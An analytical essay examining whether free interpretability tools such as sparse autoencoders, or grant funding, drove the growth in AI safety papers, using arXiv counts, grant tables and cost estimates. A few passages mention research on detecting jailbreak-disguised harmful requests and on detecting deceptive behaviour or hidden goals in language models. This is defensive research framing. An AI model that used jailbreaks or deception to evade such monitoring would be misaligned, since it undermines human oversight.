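The two studies are compatible. The NIH agreements made many different experiments easier, and nobody knew in advance which would work. An early gene finding drew researchers to one option that was known to give a fair result. Interpretability tools can have either effect. A free library that works with any model resembles the NIH agreements. A set of finished SAEs with a gallery of appealing features also makes experiments easier, but it seems more likely to narrow the research because it draws attention to one approach. One could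 check this by measuring whether papers that cite finished SAEs are more similar to one another than papers that cite general libraries.

### When an experiment takes days

In the 1990s, biologists needed at least 18 months to develop a new line of mice, and a single piece of lab equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. A newcomer to interpretability can start with one graphics card and has no lab to give up. The fourfold increase in funding is therefore probably far more than newcomers would need to enter the field, and even small grants might set off a surge. The estimate may be closer for experienced researchers, whose knowledge and reputation are worth less in a new topic.

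Fast experiments also make the timing of a surge weaker evidence of its cause. Someone who already works on steering and receives a grant could finish a paper in a few months, about as soon as someone who downloads a new library. Funding takes longer to produce papers only when it has to create new positions. Who wrote the extra papers and which models they used are therefore better evidence of the cause in this field than the dates.

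The streetlight effect should be weaker where experiments are quick. If the five researchers had a third round, staying with the known project would yield 18, while trying an unknown one first would yield 3.6 + 7.8 + 7.8 = 19.2, so even a selfish researcher would do better to explore. Someone who can test an idea in three days has many rounds before the next conference deadline. But the example assumes that one round reveals a project's exact value. Interpretability experiments are seldom so clear, and Google DeepMind's team needed much longer than a few days to decide to cut back on SAEs.

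## What does the evidence say about surges that follow new tools?

If free tools set off a surge, it should begin soon after a release and consist mostly of work on the models those tools support. These are the main releases.

| Date | Release | What it made cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | TransformerLens | Recording and editing a model's activations |
| March 2024 | Neuronpedia | Browsing SAE features on a website |
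| 2024 | SAELens | Training SAEs and loading finished ones |
| July 2024 | nnsight and NDIF | Experiments on models too large for one's own hardware |
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models |
| 2024 | Llama Scope | SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B |
| 2025 | Circuit tracer | Following a computation from feature to feature |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models |
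| May 2026 | Qwen-Scope | SAEs for seven Qwen models |

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates TransformerLens to 26 August 2022. Nanda wrote the library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains in its documentation that he wanted to shorten the wait between having an idea and seeing a result, to make it easy "for research to feel like play".

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different obstacle, the hardware needed to run large models. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory, which would fill more than a dozen of the largest graphics cards of the time. NDIF is a shared service that keeps large models running, and nnsight is the library that sends experiments to it. The reduction in code is small by comparison. In one example, changing three neurons so that the model completes "The truth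 is the" with the opposite meaning takes six lines of ordinary code, or three with nnsight.

Some of these dates are approximate. GreaterWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, a list of forum posts, dates the announcement of Neuronpedia to 25 March 2024, but *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) cites a version of the site from 2023. The GreaterWrong list also includes Nanda's open-source replication of Anthropic's SAE paper, posted in October 2023, so outsiders had working code before most of these tools existed. SAE research therefore became easier over a period of months rather than on a single day.

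### Training an SAE or downloading one

A free tool can only make a large difference if the work was expensive before. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give enough detail to estimate what one SAE costs. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens of activations from the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. They used batches of 4,096 tokens, and each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips:

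8,000,000,000 / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds

This is about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training one SAE costs about $390.

The researcher also needs the activations to train on. Storing them for one position in one layer takes about 110 terabytes, which would cost about $2,200 a month at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte. Someone who wants only one SAE can avoid this by computing the activations during training. For a layer halfway up the model, this takes roughly 1.6 times as much computation as training the SAE, so the two together cost about $1,000 and take about two and a half days.

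Many studies need more than one SAE. Training one for each of the model's 42 layers would cost about $16,000, not counting the activations, and researchers usually want several versions that differ in how many features are active at once. Gemma Scope has over 2,000 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues put the computing power used for Gemma Scope at over 20% of GPT-3's training, so the common comparison with all of GPT-3's training overstates it.

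A trained SAE of the same size is a file of about 3.8 gigabytes, which takes five minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page gives the few lines of code needed to load one with SAELens. Downloading an SAE instead of training one lets a student with one graphics card do a project that would otherwise need a grant.

Downloading trained SAEs doesn't remove every cost. More than a year after Gemma Scope, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) warned that academics still faced a barrier, citing SAE training and the fees for the commercial language models that researchers use to write and check a description of each feature.

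### One annual figure and too many causes

Interpretability preprints grew 2.6-fold in 2025, to 657, while the safety corpus grew 1.7-fold. If they had grown at the same rate as the corpus, there would have been about 450, so the surge to be explained is roughly 210 papers.

Gemma Scope is a plausible cause of the 2025 surge. Google DeepMind announced it on 31 July 2024 (*Gemma Scope*, 2024), early enough for newcomers to learn the tools and post papers in 2025. But earlier releases had no such effect on the annual counts. Interpretability's relative growth was only 0.74 in 2023, the first full year of TransformerLens, and 0.84 in 2024, when Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope came out. TransformerLens may have led to papers that nobody would otherwise have written, but too few to keep interpretability level with the rest of the field.

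Other events besides Gemma Scope's release could also explain a rise in papers in 2025. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024, citing Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop took place in the same month as Gemma Scope's release. Anthropic published its circuit-tracing research in 2025, and free code for the method followed. All of these would lead us to expect more papers in 2025, and the annual count can't separate their effects.

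Monthly counts could separate some of these causes. Suppose that 660 papers appeared in 2025. A steady 55 a month from January would fit a delayed response to Gemma Scope, while 25 a month through April and 70 a month afterwards would fit a response to the circuit-tracing work that spring. ArXiv records the day of each submission, so anyone could run the interpretability query month by month to see which pattern is closer.

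SAEs probably account for only part of the surge. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 SAE studies, including 18 from 2024 and 53 from 2025. That is an increase of 35, while interpretability preprints increased by 400. Even if the review found only one in three SAE papers, SAEs would account for about a quarter of the increase. General-purpose libraries and better open-weight models could have contributed to the rest, since they help with every kind of interpretability experiment.

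There is little data on how much these tools are used. TransformerLens had 954 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2024. SourcePulse listed about 2,000 around August 2025, along with 626 for nnsight. TransformerLens's count roughly doubled in 15 months, so interest grew during the surge. But people rarely remove a star when they stop using a library, and many who add one never run it. Yearly citations of the tool papers would be better evidence, and a count of papers whose published code loads the library would be better still.

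### Do researchers study the models that have tools?

Interpretability researchers were already concentrating on a few weak models before finished SAEs became common. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers from an earlier review. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. More capable open-weight models were available, so they suspected that engineering difficulties were partly to blame. They had an interest in that explanation because they had built a service to remove those difficulties, but the gap between the models studied and the models available is clear from their data.

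Some more recent papers state that tools influenced their choice of model. *Pando* (2026) tested interpretability methods on 720 specially trained versions of Gemma 2 2B. The team chose that model because it was quick to experiment on and both Gemma Scope and the circuit tracer supported it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment using models as TransformerLens supplies them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, picked four models partly for their prominence in the field. It notes that one of them, Qwen 2.5, did well for its size but had been studied little.

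Other researchers chose popular models to check the tools. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used public models, SAEs and feature descriptions to audit what practitioners rely on. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* covered six models and took the features, their descriptions and the texts that activate them from public sources, so its team could compare three families of SAEs without training them first.

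Gemma models appear in six of eight papers from 2025 and 2026, Llama 3.1 in five, and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 117 million weights, in four. The eight papers are the five above plus *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), *Would this change your answer?* (2026) and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). These counts aren't shares of the field, because all eight papers are about interpretability methods or tools and most of them depend on existing tools. A fair estimate would take a random sample of the 657 preprints from 2025 and record every model studied.

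Sharing a few models makes results easier to compare and errors easier to catch. But researchers who share SAEs also share the SAEs' faults. On Llama 3.1 8B, *Massive Activations* found that the free SAEs failed to reproduce between 32% and 42% of the variation in the model's activations. A strange feature in one of these SAEs may come from the SAE and not from Llama, and ten papers that find it in the same SAE would not show which.

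*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for the versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights, but not for those with 4 billion or 14 billion. Researchers could therefore compare supported and unsupported models by counting papers on the 4-, 8- and 14-billion versions before and after May 2026.

### Steering was cheap from the start

The resources needed for steering fell much less than those needed for SAE research. In 2023, Turner and colleagues already needed only a pair of prompts. That same year, Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering and showed that directions in a model's activations could control concepts such as honesty. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) attributes the wide use of contrastive activation addition, the version that averages over many prompt pairs, to its simplicity and effectiveness.

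Ostermann and colleagues counted conference papers on steering and found that the number grew 1.6-fold in 2023, 2.5-fold in 2024 and 2.6-fold in 2025. Conference papers often appear many months after the research, so the faster growth in 2024 is consistent with a response to ideas from 2023. But annual counts can't separate the effect of activation addition from that of representation engineering, or either from the effect of better open-weight models. The nearly identical growth rate in 2025 is also hard to attribute to any one release.

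Steering has its own tools. *MURANO* (2026), a tool for building interpretability experiments, cites EasyEdit2, a steering framework, and pyvene, a library for intervening on a model's activations. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page links to a browser-based steering tool. These help people who can't program and save others some time. But a researcher with a model already running needed only a few lines of code to steer it.

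Finished SAEs, by contrast, let researchers download what would have cost them hundreds or thousands of dollars to train. The number of SAE studies in the review by Lamsiyah and colleagues rose 2.9-fold between 2024 and 2025, compared with 2.6-fold for steering papers. Both counts are rough, and some papers belong to both topics. Still, SAE research should have grown much faster than steering if lower costs were the main cause of growth. The similar rates suggest that something the two topics share, such as capable open-weight models or a general rise in interest, mattered more than the SAE downloads.

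Making SAEs free didn't make them better at steering either. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) concludes that SAE-based steering has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of controlling which language a model answers in, where a steering vector computed directly from activations scored 84.5 and one made from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

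### Google DeepMind tests its own SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported how well SAEs worked on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, even when a user disguised them with a jailbreak that was not in the detector's training data. If SAE features match a model's real concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them should not depend on superficial clues and should work well on unfamiliar prompts.

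The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data. A detector with about 20 features worked on prompts like its training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

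The researchers tried to improve the method by training the SAEs further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, and it did worse than a probe trained on the originals. This suggests that the SAE was discarding information the task required.

SAEs did help the team notice a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, for example in whether they ended with brackets, so a detector could have learned to recognize the formatting rather than the harmfulness. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also uncover such problems. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

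Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in it. They said that failure on one task, which would be weak grounds for leaving a line of research, would not have been enough to persuade them. They were also influenced by other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and by how few clear successes there were after so much work. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring strange behaviour, and still thought some research on the limitations of SAEs was worthwhile.

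Later tests were mostly discouraging too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether SAEs and other tools for reading activations help AI agents judge claims about a model's behaviour. None of the three agents did better with the tools than with the model's transcript alone, and one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did significantly worse with SAEs.

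### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but felt that in the six months after Anthropic's first major paper on them, it had learned little about whether they would make models understandable. In December 2025, the team blamed this on how it had measured progress. It had tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed.

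Under the "pragmatic" approach, researchers first choose a task that would show real progress, such as extracting a hidden goal trained into a model. They then try the simplest methods, including ordinary prompting, before inventing new ones. They can still do curiosity-driven work, but the team aims to limit a first exploration to two weeks and then look for a task that can test what it found. By that standard, much of the work on improving SAEs should have stopped sooner or changed course.

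*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the comparison is unfair because interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then beat methods that skip it. The research that continues will be whatever performs best on the chosen task, which may not be the research that leads to understanding. This is a reasonable worry about long-term research, but it doesn't help distinguish a method that needs more time from one that will never work.

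The pragmatic approach has become more common but has not replaced the older one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs work on it, fewer than its estimate for sparse coding. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious research, and Barez and colleagues list the two as separate orientations among six. Some of the change may also be in what people call their work. A researcher who moves from SAEs to probes is still studying a model's internals, so a count of interpretability papers would show no decline.

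### SAE papers kept coming

If the negative results had ended interest in SAEs, papers on them should have become scarce by 2026. Lamsiyah and colleagues assigned each study in their review one main topic, which gives these totals:

| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design and methods of SAEs | 9 | 25 | 26 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Speech, images and other media | 0 | 1 | 11 |
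| Everything else | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| All SAE studies | 18 | 53 | 66 |

There is no sign of a collapse. The total for 2026 had passed that of 2025 with eleven weeks of the year left. Growth slowed from 2.9-fold in 2025 to an annualized rate of about 1.6-fold in 2026, and most of the increase came from speech, images and other media. Without those, the count rose only from 52 to 55.

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their totals as a growth curve. They chose which studies to include, and they dated each by the version they cited, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts under 2025. Some of the 2026 studies must have begun before the negative results. The dating method can't explain all of the 2026 studies, because the review cites at least seven SAE preprints that first appeared between June and September 2026.

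Only 17 of the 138 studies (12%) are mainly about safety and alignment. This may undercount safety work, because the review concentrates on language processing and because studies of SAE methods can have safety motives. But many SAE papers, like many steering papers, evidently come from people with other aims, such as improving translation, search or speech recognition.

Free tools also continued to appear after the retreat. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind published nine months after the negative results, acknowledges that the team had lowered the priority of SAE research. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they made the new suite "in response to a surge of recent work" that used SAEs, so in this case, at least, the surge helped bring about the tool.

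### Did the tools trap researchers or speed up the test?

Free tools may keep people working on a topic after it has come to look less promising. A student can download an SAE, find a flaw in it and write a paper, whether or not SAEs ever make AI safer. In the review, 44% of the studies are mainly about the design and methods of SAEs, as one would expect if the tools had become a subject in themselves. Teaching can prolong the effect. Gemma Scope 2's makers said that the ARENA course would switch its exercises to the new suite, so people entering the field would go on learning a method that its own developers had moved away from.

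On the other reading, free tools helped the field discover the weaknesses of SAEs sooner. Without public SAEs, anyone who doubted the method would have had to train one first, and supporters could have blamed a poor result on bad training. With public SAEs, everyone could test the same ones. If so, part of the rise in papers about SAE methods is criticism, and 2025 may have been a busy year for SAEs because researchers were finding out what was wrong with them.

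Google DeepMind's change of course only weakly supports this second reading. The team moved on about eight months after releasing Gemma Scope, so having the tools didn't keep it from changing direction. But it had trained those SAEs itself and could have run the same tests without releasing them. The free release mattered more to outsiders, such as those who audited feature descriptions or compared SAEs across six models.

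Dropping an idea quickly is also a benefit only if the idea deserves to be dropped. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues that the field should keep trying to get SAEs right. Its author, whom SAEs had not helped at all, thinks that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to fully understand it, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the concept to detect is already known, and with a direct steering vector when the goal is to control a model's output. SAEs make more sense when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

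Based on that advice, someone could test the two readings by sampling 50 SAE papers from the year before March 2025 and 50 from the year after. For each paper, they would record whether it compares SAEs with a simple probe or steering vector, and whether it uses SAEs for discovery or for a task where simpler methods had already performed better. If the tools speed up testing, both comparisons and discovery should be more common in the later papers. If the tools trap people, the later papers should look much like the earlier ones but have more first-time authors.

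## What does the evidence say about surges that follow money?

Free tools seem to explain only part of the growth in interpretability papers, so money could explain the rest. The LessWrong history that supplied the arXiv counts also lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million, and it classifies only about $1.04 million (0.14%) of that as interpretability funding. It calculates that interpretability gets about 37 times as much attention from researchers as that funding would predict. If that ratio were right, grants could hardly have caused the surge, but it depends heavily on which money the history counted.

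### How the factor of 37 works

The history measures attention by arXiv papers. It works out the field's average number of papers per grant dollar, then uses that average to predict how many papers each topic's grants should produce:

factor = papers on the topic / (average papers per dollar × dollars for the topic)

The interpretability query found 1,223 papers from 2020 to 2025. Dividing by the unrounded factor, 36.9, gives 33 predicted papers for $1.04 million, or one per $31,000. The cost per paper would be lower if the history also counted papers from early 2026. The history plots the base-2 logarithm of the factor, which is 5.2 for interpretability. On this scale, a topic with twice the predicted papers scores 1 and a topic with half scores −1.

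Because the factor is calculated by dividing by funding, it is very large for a topic with little recorded funding, and a small omission can change it a lot. One missing grant of $1 million would cut interpretability's factor from 37 to 19.

The factor also uses totals for the whole period, so a topic with all its grants in 2016 could get the same factor as one with all its grants in 2025. It therefore can't show whether attention or money came first. The history describes interpretability's attention as running ahead of its money, which sounds like a claim about that order, but the factor can't support one.

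### Ten more interpretability grants

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, publishes a short page about each of its grants. A search of those pages turns up ten grants for interpretability.

| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Nora Belrose's interpretability research, over four years | $2,642,273 |
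| Northeastern University | David Bau's research on interpreting language models, over two years | $1,095,017 |
| Harvard University | How language models represent their users and themselves, over two years | $1,000,000 |
| Guide Labs | Tools for diagnosing errors and guiding models, over 18 months | $750,000 |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Atticus Geiger's research, course materials and mentoring, over two years | $737,000 |
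| Leap Labs | Interpretability methods that don't depend on the type of model | $230,000 |
| Northeastern University | Mechanistic interpretability | $116,072 |
| FAR AI | A more interpretable alternative to the usual language-model design | $100,000 |
| Neel Nanda | Independent interpretability research | $70,000 |
| FAR AI | Interpretability of machine learning | $50,000 |
| Total | | $6,790,362 |

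The history records only $1.04 million for the whole topic, so it must omit at least $5.75 million from these ten grants. If the recorded $1.04 million all comes from these grants, the corrected total is $6.8 million and the factor falls to 5.7. If none of it does, the total is $7.8 million and the factor is 4.9.

The history probably omits these grants because they are small. Its 79 entries average $9.7 million, while these ten average less than $0.7 million. A history that focuses on large sums will undercount any topic whose researchers mostly get small grants.

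A factor of about 5 isn't right either, because this search looked for missing grants on only one topic. Grants are missing from other topics too. A LessWrong user who sorted Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical safety found that 68% of the $28 million, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, but the history lists only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations. A newer public database lists more than 4,500 grants and $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, some of it estimated. The factor would return to about 20 if the field's total were $2.8 billion and no other interpretability grants existed, but such a large database surely contains more of them. The factor will mean little until someone searches equally hard for grants on every topic.

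### Salaries, fellowships and venture capital

Lists of interpretability grants leave out much of the field's money, and the biggest omission is probably the salaries that AI companies pay their own researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 122 full-time equivalents in interpretability, including 40 at Anthropic. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $24 million a year, over 20 times what the history records for all years together. Even if only half of Anthropic's 40 work on interpretability, those 20 would cost $4 million a year at that salary, and companies probably pay more.

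Companies also pay researchers on other topics, so a fair test has to count everyone. The factor is a topic's share of papers divided by its share of money, for which its share of researchers can substitute. Interpretability had between 14% and 25% of the researchers in that headcount, depending on how many people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind work on it, and 14.7% to 17.2% of the arXiv papers in 2025. The factor is therefore between 0.6 and 1.2, so interpretability produces about as many papers as expected for its share of researchers. The headcount leaves out many academics, but it covers every topic in the same way.

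General grants to an organisation are harder to count because someone has to decide which topic they belong to. The history files Redwood Research's grants under AI control. They come to $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021–2023 and $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. But it also dates Redwood's formal control agenda to 2023, and Redwood was still bringing people into interpretability around then. If a third of the $32 million paid for interpretability, that would add $10.7 million to interpretability funding.

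Fellowships are also missing. Open Philanthropy files its grants to MATS under "capacity building", not AI research. Two grants totalling $2.3 million paid for research by the Winter 2024–25 cohort, in which 23% of fellows worked on interpretability. Their share would be about $540,000, half of what the history records for the whole topic. Money that recipients grant to others is just as hard to trace. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a $12 million programme, funded by Open Philanthropy, for academics and independent researchers. One of its projects is meant to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go systems, but a list of Open Philanthropy's grants would show only a payment to FAR.AI.

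The history separates venture capital from grants because investors expect a return. This matters a lot for interpretability because one company, Goodfire, raised $50 million. The table adds these sums one at a time, on the assumption that the history doesn't already include any of the ten Open Philanthropy grants.

| Money added for interpretability | Running total | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The history's own grants | $1.0 million | 37 |
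| Ten Open Philanthropy grants | $7.8 million | 4.9 |
| Interpretability's share of one pair of MATS grants | $8.4 million | 4.6 |
| A third of Redwood's grants | $19.0 million | 2.0 |
| Goodfire's venture capital | $69.0 million | 0.6 |

The factor in the last row is too low, because startups working on other safety topics also raised venture capital. Adding all $268 million they raised to the field's total brings the factor back up to 0.8, or to about 1 if the field's average leaves out money for field-building, such as training programmes. Some of these startups mainly sell security products, and Goodfire may take years to spend what it raised. The lower rows are rough, but they don't support the idea that interpretability researchers have almost no funding.

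### Ordinary science funding

Many of the papers in the arXiv count come from academics funded by ordinary research grants, and the history includes little of that money. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, estimated how much of this funding goes to interpretability at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It used a random sample of 100 grant abstracts for each year from 2018 to 2022, all from the NSF's computing directorate, and sorted them by topic. Interpretability and explainability received about 2% of the directorate's AI funding, with no substantial growth, while robustness received about 6%.

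FAS puts the NSF's total AI spending at nearly $800 million a year. If the computing directorate accounts for half, 2% of its share would be $8 million a year, more than all ten Open Philanthropy grants combined. This figure is very uncertain, because 2% of such a small sample is probably only one or two grants a year. Much of the work also has little to do with the dispute about alignment. FAS's example of an interpretability project is finding out which features of a CV raise its score in an automated ranking system. A calculation that includes this money should also include the explainability papers it pays for, which the history deliberately excluded from its count.

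### Did money come first for evaluations?

The history lists no individual grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million from 2024 on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Governments provided 79% of the money, with $36.5 million from Canada, $19.7 million from Australia, $10 million from the United States and $9.8 million from the European Union. Most of the rest came from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and the AI Safety Fund, which is run by an association of AI companies.

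Research on evaluations is older than the recorded grants, so those grants did not start it. ARC Evals, now called METR, started in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, and evaluators had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. These organisations had staff to pay, so the lack of recorded grants before 2024 is more likely a gap in the data than a sign that nobody funded evaluations.

The later total, by contrast, overstates research spending. It includes a five-year Canadian budget and a four-year Australian one. Spread evenly, they come to about $12 million a year, but the history records the full $56 million at once. The governments could also cut these budgets, and part of the money will pay for things other than research.

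It is hard to tell so soon whether publications followed. The conference tracker, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, found 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations from 2019 to 2026. It found 657 on interpretability, which had about a ninetieth of the recorded grant money. But the second round of the AI Safety Fund came in December 2025, too late for most recipients to have a paper at a conference by mid-2026. Government institutes also publish many of their results as reports, which a count of conference papers would miss. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network.

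Open Philanthropy earmarked money for capability evaluations because, as it argued in its call for proposals, they were not on track to play the role others expected of them. AI companies and governments were already making promises that depended on these evaluations, such as pausing the training of stronger models once a model passes a capability threshold. Open Philanthropy was trying to fund the work ahead of demand. There is no comparable episode for interpretability in these records.

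### Governance is a better case

Annual funding for AI governance rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. More than half of that increase had happened by the end of 2022, as funding reached $3.6 million in 2021 and $10.3 million in 2022. ChatGPT came out near the end of 2022, so the dates only partly support the history's claim that ChatGPT caused the rise.

The 46-fold rise also depends on the years compared. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start CSET, the Georgetown centre that maps research by citation. Spread evenly, that is $11 million a year. The series must exclude this grant, because its figure for 2020 is only $1.5 million. With CSET added, governance funding rose 2.4-fold between 2020 and 2023, from $12.5 million to $29.4 million, compared with 12-fold without it. The big jump then comes in 2019, three years before ChatGPT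 was released.

That makes governance a plausible case of money arriving first, and according to the history, its grants ran ahead of its papers. But neither available count is a good measure of what the money produced. The tracker has only 26 policy and governance papers in eight years, because researchers in this area mostly write reports for policymakers. The history lists 5 governance events in 2022–2023 and 26 from 2024 to mid-2026, but most of the later events are summits, laws and commitments, which governments had their own reasons to pursue after ChatGPT. The history also, by its own account, covers recent years more thoroughly, so the increase is weak evidence that the grants produced results after a delay of a few years.

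AI control also appears to have been funded before papers on it were published, but this may be due to how the grants were labelled. The history counts Redwood's grants from 2021 and 2022 as control money, although Redwood had not yet formalised the agenda. If a data collector labels old grants by what the recipient later became known for, money will seem to come first even when the funder meant to support other work.

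### What happened when funders pulled back?

If grants drove the growth in papers, output should slow a year or more after funding falls. The FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million when it launched in 2022, gave $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients, and stopped that November when its parent company collapsed. The bankruptcy was unrelated to the merits of any research topic, so it is a better natural experiment than most tool releases.

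The arXiv safety corpus shows no slowdown, growing 2.1-fold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in 2024. Interpretability papers grew more slowly, by 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold. Lost FTX money could explain some of that gap, since Redwood had received about a third of the named grants. But relabelling older academic work as "AI safety" would produce the same pattern. A better test would track researchers who lost FTX money and compare them with similar people who had never applied for it.

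Open Philanthropy pulled back more gradually. By the same sorting of its database, its technical safety grants other than evaluations fell by about 80% between 2022 and 2024. A commenter from Open Philanthropy replied that the 2024 figure was too low because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. Open Philanthropy has since put the year's total at about $50 million. If the mix of topics was the same as in the $28 million first counted, grants outside evaluations still fell by almost two thirds.

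Interpretability papers rose sharply in 2025, one to three years after those cuts began, which makes it unlikely that general technical safety grants set off the surge. But Open Philanthropy may have spared interpretability when it cut other topics, so the size of its interpretability grants is also relevant.

### How many papers could the grants have paid for?

The five largest grants in the table come to about $2.6 million a year if all were running at once. At $200,000 per researcher, that pays for 13 people, who would produce 39 papers a year if each wrote three. Interpretability preprints rose by 400 in 2025, so the grants could account for about a tenth of the increase. If the money went to students and junior researchers at $100,000 each, the share would be about a fifth. These estimates are generous, because some recipients would have written papers without the money.

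The recipients were mostly people already in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* dates one grant to September 2023, and its *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* mentions earlier support in November 2022. The two FAR AI grants backed work with Alex Tamkin, who already held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Open Philanthropy explains in *Leap Labs Interpretability Research* that it relied mainly on an outside technical adviser's recommendation. An EleutherAI leader recalled discussing the group's recent and current interpretability work with the funder before the group received its grant. This looks more like money following researchers than an open call attracting new ones.

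A grant that pays for tools or teaching can have more influence than its size suggests. Open Philanthropy funded Guide Labs on the understanding that its tools would be free to the public. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* covers free course materials and a mentorship programme as well as research. These two grants make up 22% of the money in the table. Open Philanthropy's $70,000 for Nanda's independent research is one of the smallest grants. Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, and if the grant paid for any of the time he spent on it, the money may have helped more people write papers than the largest grant did.

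Larger sums earmarked for interpretability came only later. In 2025 Open Philanthropy announced $40 million for technical safety, and its *TAIS RFP* (2025) lists 21 research areas. These include work that uses a network's intermediate representations to predict, monitor or modify its behaviour, which covers both probes and steering. Recipients with a team in place might have finished a paper that year, but those who had to hire first would publish in 2026 or later.

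Schmidt Sciences then opened a pilot programme specifically for interpretability, with a deadline in May 2026. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them towards truthfulness. The programme came too late to have caused the surge of 2025, but it could provide a clean test of the funding explanation. If funding leads researchers to publish more on these topics, recipients should publish more on them from about 2027 than applicants who narrowly missed out.

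### Whom do the authors acknowledge?

The conference tracker provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's list of grants. It searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a curated list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy is by far the most credited of the safety philanthropies, but 120 is only about 5% of the papers. The tracker linked about 600 papers, or 26%, to at least one organisation or funder on its list, counting papers with even one author at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

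The share of papers with a link was 5 of 9 in 2019 and 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a baseline, since the underlying rate could have been anything from about 20% to 85%. Subtracting 2026 from the totals gives a better baseline of about 450 linked papers out of 1,329 from 2019 to 2025, or a third. On these figures the share roughly halved in 2026, though the tracker's creators call the decline slight.

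Papers with no known link to safety organisations or their funders rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026, accounting for 85% of the total increase. Most of the growth at these conferences therefore seems to come from researchers outside those groups. Many are presumably paid through university salaries, company jobs or ordinary science grants. That money was probably not earmarked for AI safety, and a safety funder that changed its priorities would have little direct influence on these researchers.

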